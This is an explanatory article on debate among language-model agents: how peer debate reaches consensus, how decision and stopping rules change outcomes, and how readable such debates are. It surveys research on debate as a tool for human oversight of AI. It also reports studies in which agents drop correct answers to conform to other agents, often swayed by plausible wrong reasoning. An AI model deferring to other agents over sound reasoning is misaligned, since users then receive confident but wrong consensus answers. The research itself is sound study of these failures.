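# Debate among language models that ends in consensus, and whether people can follow it

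## How language models debate toward a shared answer

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what text comes next. It answers a question by producing one fragment of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. In peer debate, several running copies of a language model, which researchers call agents, answer the same question separately. They then read one another's answers and revise their own, usually repeating this until they all give the same answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the basic procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, and other researchers have since built many variants. Researchers hoped that the agents would catch one another's mistakes and reach a better answer together than any one copy produced alone.

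### Why copies of one model disagree

Copies of the same language model can disagree because chance affects what each one writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one at random, with likelier fragments coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At zero, the software always takes the likeliest fragment. Above zero, two copies given the same question can produce different words early on and reach different answers.

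*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) distinguishes a model's uncertainty over the possible answers from the random draw that selects one. If the model puts nearly all its weight on one answer, its copies agree from the start. Du and colleagues found that copies tended to agree on facts the model was sure of and differ on facts it was unsure of. Asking the copies how confident they were did not reveal this uncertainty, because they reported high confidence either way. Disagreement among copies can therefore reveal that an answer is uncertain when a single copy would have given it without warning.

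Agents usually write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning, and the simplest way to get it is to add "Let's think step by step" to the question. In a debate, the other agents see the working as well as the answer, so they can check the steps.

To find out whether a method helps, researchers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the percentage answered correctly. GSM8K, for example, consists of school maths problems in words, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions. Scores vary from run to run. Choi and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, five times on the same arithmetic problems and got an average of 81.4%, with a spread of about four points. Scores are also less reliable when there are fewer questions. On 100 questions, the number Du and colleagues used for most of their tasks, a method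 that would get 80% right in the long run will often score 76% or 84% by luck.

### The basic procedure

Peer debate in its original form needs no further training and no access to a model's insides. Ordinary software passes text back and forth:

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes a solution. In the debates that Du and colleagues print, this is round 1.
2. The software copies the other agents' solutions into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer.
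3. The software repeats step 2 with the updated solutions for some number of rounds.
4. The shared answer becomes the result. If the agents still differ, some rule has to pick one, typically a majority vote.

The prompt in step 2 is short. For school maths, it is an instruction to use the other agents' solutions "as additional information" and answer the original problem again.

Choi and colleagues put the same loop into symbols. In a slightly simplified form, write x for the question and y(i, t) for the answer that agent i gives in round t. For every round after the first,

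y(i, t) = D(x; y(j, t−1) for every j in N(i))

where N(i) is the set of agents whose previous answers agent i can see, its own included, and D stands for one round of reading and rewriting. After the last round, T, a voting function V turns the n final answers into one:

result = V(y(1, T), …, y(n, T))

If T = 1, the agents exchange nothing and V counts their opening answers, so a majority vote is a special case of debate, which makes the two easier to compare. All agents revise at once, so none of them sees what the others are writing in the current round. D is only another call to the model with a longer prompt. No step checks an answer against anything outside the loop.

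Du and colleagues tested the procedure on gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model from early 2023, mostly with three agents and two rounds of debate. They compared debate with a single agent, a single agent that reviews its own answer, and, on some tasks, a majority vote.

| Task (% correct) | One agent | One agent, self-review | Majority vote | Peer debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
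| School maths (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | not tested | 73.8 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | not tested | 45.2 |

These numbers are now of historical interest, since far stronger models have replaced gpt-3.5-turbo. Debate beat the vote by almost 13 points on arithmetic, but by only four questions in a hundred on school maths, a lead that chance could easily produce. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the last three tasks on the grounds that individual responses are hard to compare, although MMLU answers are single letters and easy to count. Choi and colleagues, and others who ran later tests, attribute most of the gain from debate to the vote.

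In some published debates, the models reach a correct answer that none of them first proposed, which a vote could not do. Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and asked how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute if, 40% of the way through, a forced restart takes 20 minutes and the download has to begin again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. With Bard's attempt added to its prompt, ChatGPT then calculated 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes, which is correct. On 20 school maths problems, a very small test, Bard solved 11, ChatGPT 14, and the pair in debate 17.

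### One question, two endings

Debate can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. In another problem from the same collection, Courtney reported that 48 people attended a concert, which overstated the true number by 20%. The true number is 40, because 40 plus 20% of 40 is 48. An easy mistake is to take 20% off 48, which gives 38.4, or 38 after rounding. Du and colleagues print a debate in which one agent opened with 40 and the other with 38.4. In round 2, the first agent wrote that the other's answer was incorrect, but then calculated 48 × 0.8 = 38.4 anyway. By round 3, both agents gave 38 and endorsed each other's reasoning.

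Suppose three agents, A, B and C, debate the concert question. A first answers 40, while B and C first answer 38. The debate can then end in two ways.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 (both debates) | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Right ending, round 2 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Right ending, round 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong ending, round 2 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Wrong ending, round 3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

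When the debate ends on the right answer, B reads A's solution and checks its own answer of 38. Adding 20% to 38 gives 45.6, not 48, so B changes to 40. C's next prompt then includes that check and two answers of 40, and C changes to 40 in round 3. When the debate ends on the wrong answer, A reads two solutions that both take 20% off 48, writes that the percentage must apply to the reported figure, and changes to 38. In round 3, the three models only state that they agree.

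A majority vote on the opening answers gives 38 in both debates, which is wrong. In one debate, the agents reach the correct answer through discussion. In the other, they settle on 38 and drop the only correct solution along the way. Someone who reads only the last round of either debate sees all three agents agree.

### Agents under orders to disagree

Agent A lost its correct answer partly because the procedure didn't require A to defend it. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, also from May 2023, instead gives the agents opposing sides. One agent takes the affirmative side, and the other is prompted to disagree. They speak in a fixed order, and each sees the whole debate so far. After every exchange, a third agent judges whether a correct solution has emerged, and if so the debate stops. If the debaters reach the limit on exchanges without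 one, the judge extracts an answer from the record, so the debaters never have to agree.

The researchers forced the disagreement because they saw that a single model reviewing its own work tends to repeat the answer it has settled on. In one of their puzzles, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius, and the model has to work out how many turns the small circle makes. Step-by-step reasoning gave 3, and so did self-review. In the debate, the negative side objected that the trip around the large circle adds another turn, and the judge accepted the correct answer, 4.

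On 200 counter-intuitive questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a majority vote over several attempts and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% without debate. The researchers ran their experiments at temperature zero, so the variety in the debate had to come from the opposed roles. If they also used that setting for the majority vote, the attempts would have varied very little, and the comparison overstates the advantage of debate.

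### Debate as a way to oversee AI

An earlier paper, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), proposed debate between AI systems for a different purpose, which was to help people supervise a system whose answers are too complicated for them to check. In this judged debate, two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss.

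In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The argument has narrowed to a point that the judge can settle without knowing much about travel. Switching to Hawaii halfway through would have lost Alice the debate, because it would have conceded that Bali beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural compared with human discussion, where both sides learn as they talk.

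The same narrowing works on questions far too large to check in full. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some huge number, and also how many lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. In complexity theory, a judge who is limited to fast computation and only inspects answers can handle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

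Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a question to test by experiment, and their own experiment was modest. Two agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that served as judge, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) also noted a theoretical gap. The original scheme lets the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, so they designed versions that need only a polynomial number. Work on judged debate continues, for instance in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

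*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes peer debate from judged debate by purpose. Peer debate is meant to generate a better answer, while judged debate is meant to help a judge assess answers that the judge could not produce or verify unaided. Judged debate is also mainly a training method, so once the agents have been trained, a user can take the answer without the debate. Peer debate happens each time someone asks a question, usually without training the models for it.

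The incentives differ just as much. An agent in a judged debate does worse by conceding, so a point that neither side disputes has gone unchallenged by an opponent that had strong reason to attack it. In peer debate, agents are prompted to borrow from each other, and an agent loses nothing by changing its answer. The agents then decide the answer themselves, by agreeing or voting, whereas in judged debate someone outside the argument decides. The design with assigned sides takes its opponents and judge from the oversight tradition, but it is still meant to produce better answers, and its judge is also a language model.

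### What users meet today

Several companies now offer systems in which multiple agents work on one request, though few closely resemble the 2023 procedure. xAI's documentation page *Multi Agent*, last updated in November 2026, describes a service in which 4 or 16 agents discuss a query and a leader agent writes the answer. By default, the user gets only the leader's answer and its calls to tools such as web search. The service returns the other agents' reasoning only on request, and in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature for programmers, off by default, in which agents message one another directly and can challenge one another's findings. The user can open any agent's transcript. In OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a root agent hands parts of a task to subagents and combines their results, which is delegation more than debate.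 Microsoft's Model Council mode runs a GPT model and a Claude model on the same question, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. Of the four, xAI's service is closest to a peer debate that ends in one answer, and it shows the user the least of the discussion.

Anyone who relies on such a system needs to know whether debate works better than asking several times and taking the most common answer, and whether a person can follow the debate. Following it means knowing which agent held which answer, what changed and when, and what reasons the agents gave for the change. A debate can help without being easy to follow, and the reverse is also true. Agents might reach the correct answer, 40, through an exchange that no reader could reconstruct, while the debate that ends on the wrong answer, 38, takes three rounds and is easy to read.

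## What counts as consensus and who decides

A peer debate reaches consensus when the agents' answers satisfy an agreement rule, and whoever builds the system chooses that rule. "The agents agreed" can mean that they all gave the same answer, that most of them did, or only that they had stopped changing their answers. The same exchange can produce different final answers under different rules.

### Five ways to end the same debate

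Let C(t) be the share of agents that give the most common answer in round t, a measure that *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) uses to track debates. The usual rules are then easy to state:

- Unanimity requires C(t) = 1.
- A majority requires C(t) to be above one half.
- A supermajority requires a larger share, often about two thirds.
- Stability requires that no agent changes its answer from one round to the next. It puts no condition on C(t), so agents stuck at 40, 40 and 38 are stable.
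- A judge's ruling requires only that a person or another model picks an answer. The agents may still disagree, so a ruling can settle a debate without any consensus.

In the concert problem, where the right answer is 40, agent A opens with 40 and agents B and C open with 38. All three end on 40 in one version of the debate and on 38 in the other. Suppose the software checks the rule after every round, starting with the opening answers.

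| Rule | Debate that ends on 40 | Debate that ends on 38 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 38, after round 1 | 38, after round 1 |
| Supermajority (more than 66%) | 38, after round 1 | 38, after round 1 |
| Unanimity | 40, after round 3 | 38, after round 2 |
| Stability | 40, after round 4 if nobody changes again | 38, after round 3 |
| Judge's ruling | 40 or 38, depending on the judge | 40 or 38, depending on the judge |

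Under the majority rule, the debate stops before anyone has read A's correct solution. If the software waited for one exchange before counting, the same rule would return 40 in the left-hand debate. The wording of the threshold also matters. Two agents out of three (66.7%) meet a threshold of "more than 66%" but not "more than two thirds", so the second wording would keep the left-hand debate going until it reached 40. In the right-hand debate, a stricter threshold only delays the wrong answer, and only a judge who goes back to A's opening solution can correct it.

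A consensus rule can also fail to produce an answer. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), the share of 500 questions without a majority answer rose from 0.4% to 15.2% after one round of ordinary debate. When agents had to back each claim with a named ground, the share after one round was 0.4%. Systems therefore need a fallback. In the debates collected for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a moderator model chose the answer if the agents had not agreed after five rounds. The fallback can fail too. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reviewed 100 failed debates and found 17 in which the right answer had come up but the final selection step did not choose it.

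### Voting against declared agreement

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules on six tasks. All three agents ran on the same version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and played expert roles that the model invented for each question. Under the three consensus rules, the agents spoke in turn and each declared whether it agreed with the current solution. The debate stopped once more than half, more than 66% or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. The software counted these declarations and never compared the agents' answers. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on one another's final solutions. Depending on the rule, they cast one vote each, ranked the solutions, divided points among them or approved as many as they liked.

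| Average score | Small model, voting | Small model, consensus | Large model, voting | Large model, consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Expert science questions (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
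| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The first three tasks mainly test knowledge, and the last three mainly test reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues concluded from the small model's results that consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8 points on average, and voting suits reasoning tasks, where it led by 13.2.

The large model's results support a much weaker conclusion. Its average gap on knowledge tasks was only 0.7 points. On reasoning tasks, voting led by 4.4 points, all from reading comprehension. The small model's enormous gap on murder mysteries arose partly because it failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules, and the gap disappeared with the large model. Even within reading comprehension, the best rule varied. The small model did better with voting when the passage contained an answer and with consensus when it did not.

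The experiment changed the length of the discussion as well as the decision rule. Debates took 1.42 rounds on average under the consensus rules and 3.38 under the voting rules, because voting could not start before round three. As expected with three agents, majority and supermajority gave similar results, with 80.0% and 79.3% of MMLU debates ending in the first round, compared with 59.5% under unanimity. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of MMLU debates because the agents approved nearly everything and the votes tied. Kaesberg and colleagues left it out of the voting averages.

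### Who sees whose answers

Researchers describe who reads whom as a graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow from j to i means that agent i reads agent j's last answer. In the equation for a round, y(i, t) = D(x; y(j, t−1) for every j in N(i)), the set N(i) consists of agent i and every agent with an arrow to it. If the arrows change between rounds, N(i) becomes N(i, t). An arrow may carry more than the answer. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) gives each agent a state made up of its answer, its reasoning and its confidence.

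If each of n agents reads all the others, a round takes n(n−1) messages, and if each reads only k others, it takes nk. For ten agents, that means 90 messages, or 20 if each reads two neighbours. But arguments spread more slowly when agents read fewer others. If the ten agents form a ring and each reads the agents on either side, a correct solution needs five exchanges to reach the opposite agent, so a two-round debate would end before it got there.

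Redrawing the links between agents at random each round avoids the delay, because an argument can reach distant agents directly. In *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (2025), this layout was the most accurate and used the least compute on several tasks. A ring with a few fixed shortcuts was moderately accurate and used a moderate amount of compute, but its agents moved toward consensus more steadily.

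In a star, the other agents communicate only with a central agent. With B at the centre of the concert debate, C would learn of A's correct solution only if B passed it on, so B could decide the outcome without having extra votes. A chain also gives the agents unequal information. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), the first agent in the chain saw no other answers and the last saw all the others, although every answer counted equally in the final vote.

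### Speaking at once or in turn

In the basic procedure, all agents write at once. If they speak in turn, each agent also reads what earlier speakers wrote in the current round, so only the first speaker's opening answer is independent. If B opened the concert debate with 38, A might never write down 40.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested both arrangements on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to choose one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or the post gives too little information. Debates ran for up to four rounds, and the models were instructed to change their verdict if necessary, but not just for the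 sake of agreeing.

When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed in round 1 on 66.1% of the dilemmas, agreed in a later round on another 24.5%, and never agreed on 9.4%. In these debates, Claude changed its opening verdict on 28.2% of the dilemmas and GPT-4.1 on 3.1%.

That impression reversed when the models spoke in turn. With Claude first, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, because GPT-4.1 usually gave the verdict it had just read. With GPT-4.1 first, only about 40% did. The two models agreed 66% of the time when neither saw the other's verdict, so Claude agreed less often after reading GPT-4.1's verdict than it did independently. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing that verdict by about nine. For Claude the multiplier was close to one, so earlier verdicts had almost no effect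 on average across their debates.

When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had three models speak in turn, the models reached consensus on virtually every dilemma, but the speaking order affected which verdict they agreed on. GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of dilemmas to "not at fault" when it spoke first and Claude third. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the experiment can't show which order gives better verdicts. The researchers also ran each debate only once, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Even so, the near-perfect rate of consensus here reflects the speaking order more than the dilemmas.

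Designers can keep agents somewhat independent even when the agents debate in turn. Kaesberg and colleagues had each agent draft its own solution before reading any other, which raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points on average. When agents could communicate only by seeing the previous round's solutions, accuracy rose by 7.4 points.

Designers can also push debates toward faster agreement. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three small models forecast the economic impact of 20 events. When a judge model ranked the agents after the first round and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second, the spread of forecasts shrank more than in ordinary debate. But removing one of three forecasts can itself narrow the spread, so some of this apparent consensus may come from counting fewer agents.

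### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds, but this wastes computation on easy questions. Stopping at unanimity is faster but doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), accuracy on debates stopped this way ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%. Two other methods are more elaborate and treat stopping as a statistical problem.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed for deciding when to stop collecting data. It works as follows:

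1. Run some practice debates. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions align, from 0 to 1.
2. Fit one curve, f1, to the scores from debates that have usefully converged, and another, f0, to the scores from those that have not.
3. In a new debate, take the judge's score s after each round and calculate log(f1(s)/f0(s)). The result is positive when the score is more typical of useful convergence.
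4. Add the results up over the rounds. Stop and return the answer if the total reaches +2.94. Stop and report that there is no consensus if it falls to −2.94. Otherwise run another round, up to a limit of eight.

The threshold is log(0.95/0.05), which corresponds to a 5% risk of each kind of mistake. In Morandi's worked example, the two curves centre on scores of 0.67 and 0.37. A first score of 0.85 adds 4.71, so the debate stops at once with a consensus. A first score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, so the debate stops without one. By the same formula, a first score of 0.60 adds only 0.90, so the debate continues. If the next score is 0.70, it adds 2.14, and the total of 3.04 ends the debate after two rounds.

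The error guarantee assumes that scores in successive rounds are independent, but they are not when agents read one another. Morandi found a bigger problem when he tested the method with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, with Claude as the judge. For this test he fitted the curves to debates that had ended in right and wrong answers.

On school maths, the method stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and scored 97.0%, with about 4 model calls per question. Five fixed rounds scored 99.0% with 15 calls, and a majority vote on the opening answers scored the same with 3. On multiple-choice exam questions, 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round limit. The judge gave an average score of 0.93 to debates that ended right and 0.95 to those that ended wrong, so the test could not use the judge's scores to tell them apart. This problem showed up in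 the practice debates, before anyone had to rely on the method.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, instead look for the point at which further rounds stop changing the overall results. Their main experiments used seven agents and at most ten rounds:

1. Run debates on many questions whose answers are known. After each round, count how many of the seven agents are right on each question.
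2. Fit a smooth distribution to those counts. It combines two beta-binomial distributions, so it can have one peak for questions that most agents get right and another for questions that most get wrong.
3. Measure the largest gap between this round's cumulative curve and the last round's. Statisticians call this gap the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. Stop once the gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

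This ended the debates after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with running all ten. Requiring two quiet rounds proved useful in one test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the gap fell below the threshold by round 3, rose again, and did not settle until round 6.

The method requires knowing which agents are right, so a user cannot rely on it to decide when to stop a debate on a new question. It can help the user estimate how many rounds to allow for similar questions. It also tracks the whole batch rather than any single debate, so the counts of correct agents can stay the same if the agents abandon the right answer on one question and find it on another. Agents can be wrong even when the distribution is stable. On one benchmark, Hu and colleagues saw the counts gather at zero and seven, as the agents became right together or wrong together.

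### When two wordings are the same answer

Except when agents simply declare that they agree, these rules need a way to tell whether two answers match. This is trivial for multiple-choice letters but harder for numbers. If B had answered 38 in the concert problem and C had answered 38.4, both would have made the same mistake, but a strict numerical comparison would produce three different answers and no majority.

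When agents answer with dates, whether they count as agreeing can depend on the order in which software compares their answers. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a rule that treats a missing month or day as compatible with any value, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. Suppose three agents give these three answers, and the software compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If "2000" comes first, all three land in one group and the debate is unanimous. If 1 January comes first, the result is two against one. Chejarla avoids the problem by comparing every answer with a single fixed one, which works when a system has one main answer to check but not when all the agents have equal standing.

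When agents answer in free text, systems usually have another model compare the answers. This model has to recognise that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, and that two similar sentences may give different answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two errors. The model may split one answer into several groups, which makes the agents seem more divided than they are, or merge different answers, which makes them seem more united.

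Comparing answers by meaning works fairly well when the answers are short and factual. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) used a model to group ten answers to each of 100 questions by meaning. Claude 4.5 checked the groups, people reviewed its verdicts, and the grouping was 94% accurate. That figure doesn't cover debates about a diagnosis or a policy, which produce longer answers that can agree on one point and differ on another.

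Under unanimity, a single false split, where equivalent answers are counted as different, prolongs a debate that should have ended. This wastes computation and gives the agents another chance to abandon a correct answer, but anyone can see the extra rounds in the transcript. A false merge, where different answers are counted as the same, ends the debate too early. If one agent recommends stopping a drug and another recommends reducing the dose, a model that classifies both as "change the medication" will report a consensus that doesn't exist, and a user who sees only the final answer can't detect the mistake.

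## Why the agents come to agree

Agents converge when their answers move closer together over the rounds, whether or not they end up right. They do so mostly because they read one another's responses, not because they have more time to think. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of each of three small open models debate for twelve rounds. Control copies reconsidered the same questions just as often without seeing any other copy's responses. Of the groups that started divided, 94–99% were unanimous by the last round of debate, compared with about 36% in the control.

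### Four explanations for one change

In the concert debate that ends on the wrong answer, agent A opens with the correct answer, 40, reads solutions from B and C that both give 38, and changes to 38. At least four things could explain this. Their argument may have looked better than A's, although it wasn't. A may have sided with the majority. It may have deferred to B and C because of who they were, for instance if its prompt described them as experts. Or A may have written 38 on a second attempt even without seeing their solutions.

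To separate these explanations, researchers can rerun the round many times with one thing changed and compare how often A gives way.

| Possible cause | Change to A's prompt | Result that would point to this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance variation | Remove the other solutions and ask again | A drops 40 about as often as before |
| Numbers | Show only bare answers, and vary how many are 38 | A drops 40 more often as the count rises |
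| Argument | Keep the answers but replace the working with text that solves nothing | A drops 40 less often |
| Deference | Keep every word but name a different author | The rate depends on the author |

Conformity means changing an answer because others hold it, not because of the reasons they give, so it includes both following a majority and deferring to another agent. Social psychologists distinguish two motives for it, and *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. People under informational influence conform because they want to be right and treat others as a source of information, while those under normative influence want to avoid conflict or be accepted. It is unclear whether a language model has anything like the second motive, so it is safer to ask which part of the prompt changed the answer.

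### How often agents change their minds alone

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran several of these tests on the same questions. Five agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. On 1,040 of those, each agent then answered again in three separate versions of the next round, once after reconsidering alone, once after seeing the other agents' answers, and once after seeing their answers and full reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question.

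Hao and colleagues then sorted the cases by the least it took to change the agent's answer. They attributed a change to peers only if the agent had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and then switched to one that a peer had given. In 1,687 cases, the agent never changed its answer. The percentages below are shares of the other 3,513.

| What was enough to change the answer | Cases | Share of changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
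| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 55% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 27% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 487 | 14% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other patterns | 143 | 4% | – | – | – |

Of the 2,436 changes that followed a look at the peers' answers, 55% came from agents that also changed their answer when they reconsidered alone. More than half of the changes can therefore be explained without the peers' influence. This share could be too high, because an agent that changed its answer alone goes in the first row even if its peers would also have moved it. It could also be too low. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, so some changes in the second and third rows may also be due to chance.

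Asking a model the same question again can also change its answer. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate varies widely between models. On questions where copies of the same model had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered without seeing its peers' answers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them may have made it less likely to change its own.

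Corrections don't outnumber new errors in the third row, which suggests that better arguments didn't drive the changes. But these were the cases that nothing else had moved, so they may be unusual. When Hao and colleagues compared agents with equal support from their peers, they found a clearer sign that agents can tell right answers from wrong ones. Wrong agents with at least one correct peer moved to the right answer about 8 or 9 percentage points more often than right agents moved to a wrong one. This gap was about the same with and without the peers' reasoning, so GPT-4o probably recognised some correct answers when it saw them and learned little more from the arguments.

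### What the reasons contribute

Reasons make a peer more persuasive. Batra and colleagues edited the messages that agents received and measured how this changed the odds that an agent would choose the peer's answer over its own. On one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a bare answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8 on average, while the reasoning without its final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. Removing that line doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer, since the reasoning often reveals the answer.

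Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested whether the content of an explanation matters more than who presents it. They paired models that disagreed on a yes-or-no question, showed one model the other's answer and explanation, and asked it to decide again. Their influence score is the average rise in the probability that the listener gives the peer's answer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete reversal. In one test, they swapped the two sides, so that each model read its own answer and explanation as the peer's and the peer's as its own. The score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had been only 0.11 when it listened to Llama-70B, rose to 0.39 when its own explanation was presented as Llama's. Llama's score fell from 0.58 to 0.43 after the swap. Both models gave more weight to gpt-oss-20b's explanations, whichever model they were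 attributed to.

An explanation can be persuasive without being sound. Hao and colleagues gave agents a wrong answer from a single peer and varied the text that came with it. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the differences between columns matter more than the values themselves.

| Adopted the wrong answer (%) | Bare answer | Text that solves nothing | Plausible wrong reasoning |
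| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 78.2 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.0 | 11.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 23.4 | 36.4 | 54.4 |

Text that only resembled reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to give in and DeepSeek less likely. Plausible reasoning about the actual question was the most effective with all three models, although it was the longest text. Agent A receives this kind of message in the concert problem, where the mistake that leads to 38 is easy to make.

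Peers' messages often sway an agent before it does any reasoning of its own. Batra and colleagues took cases in which an agent changed its answer, and forced it to answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages. On Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of these forced answers matched the answer the agent gave when left to continue, compared with 22% for changes made without peers. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma-4-E4B. But inserting reasoning from an unrelated question before the forced answer shrank the gap on Qwen from 43 points to 5, so the early choice was not firmly fixed.

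### What the numbers contribute

A correct agent is most likely to abandon its answer when none of its peers agree with it. Hao and colleagues studied agents that began with the right answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone. When three of their four peers agreed with them, only 6% switched to a wrong answer after seeing the peers' answers. That share rose to 22% with two supporters, 42% with one, and 68% with none. When agents without supporters also saw their peers' reasoning, 96% switched, although this figure is based on only 98 cases.

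The question itself may explain part of this pattern, since an answer that no other copy gave is probably one to which the model assigns a low probability. Hao and colleagues therefore also held the question and the agent's wrong opening answer fixed and changed only the peers' bare answers. Accuracy rose from 6% when none of the four peers was correct to 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. The largest increase came when wrong answers were no longer the majority among the peers.

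In live debates, this pull usually leads the group to the answer most members gave at the start. Among Batra and colleagues' groups that began split two to one and became unanimous within three rounds, 73–83% settled on the original majority's answer.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) scripted the peers' answers. Across 23 open models, one wrong peer reversed 11% of correct answers to general exam questions, and four wrong peers reversed 23%. When one agent in a mostly wrong group gave the right answer, 15% were reversed. A second agent defending 40 would therefore probably have helped A. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), however, ten peers were often no more persuasive than five, and models gave way mostly to answers close to their own.

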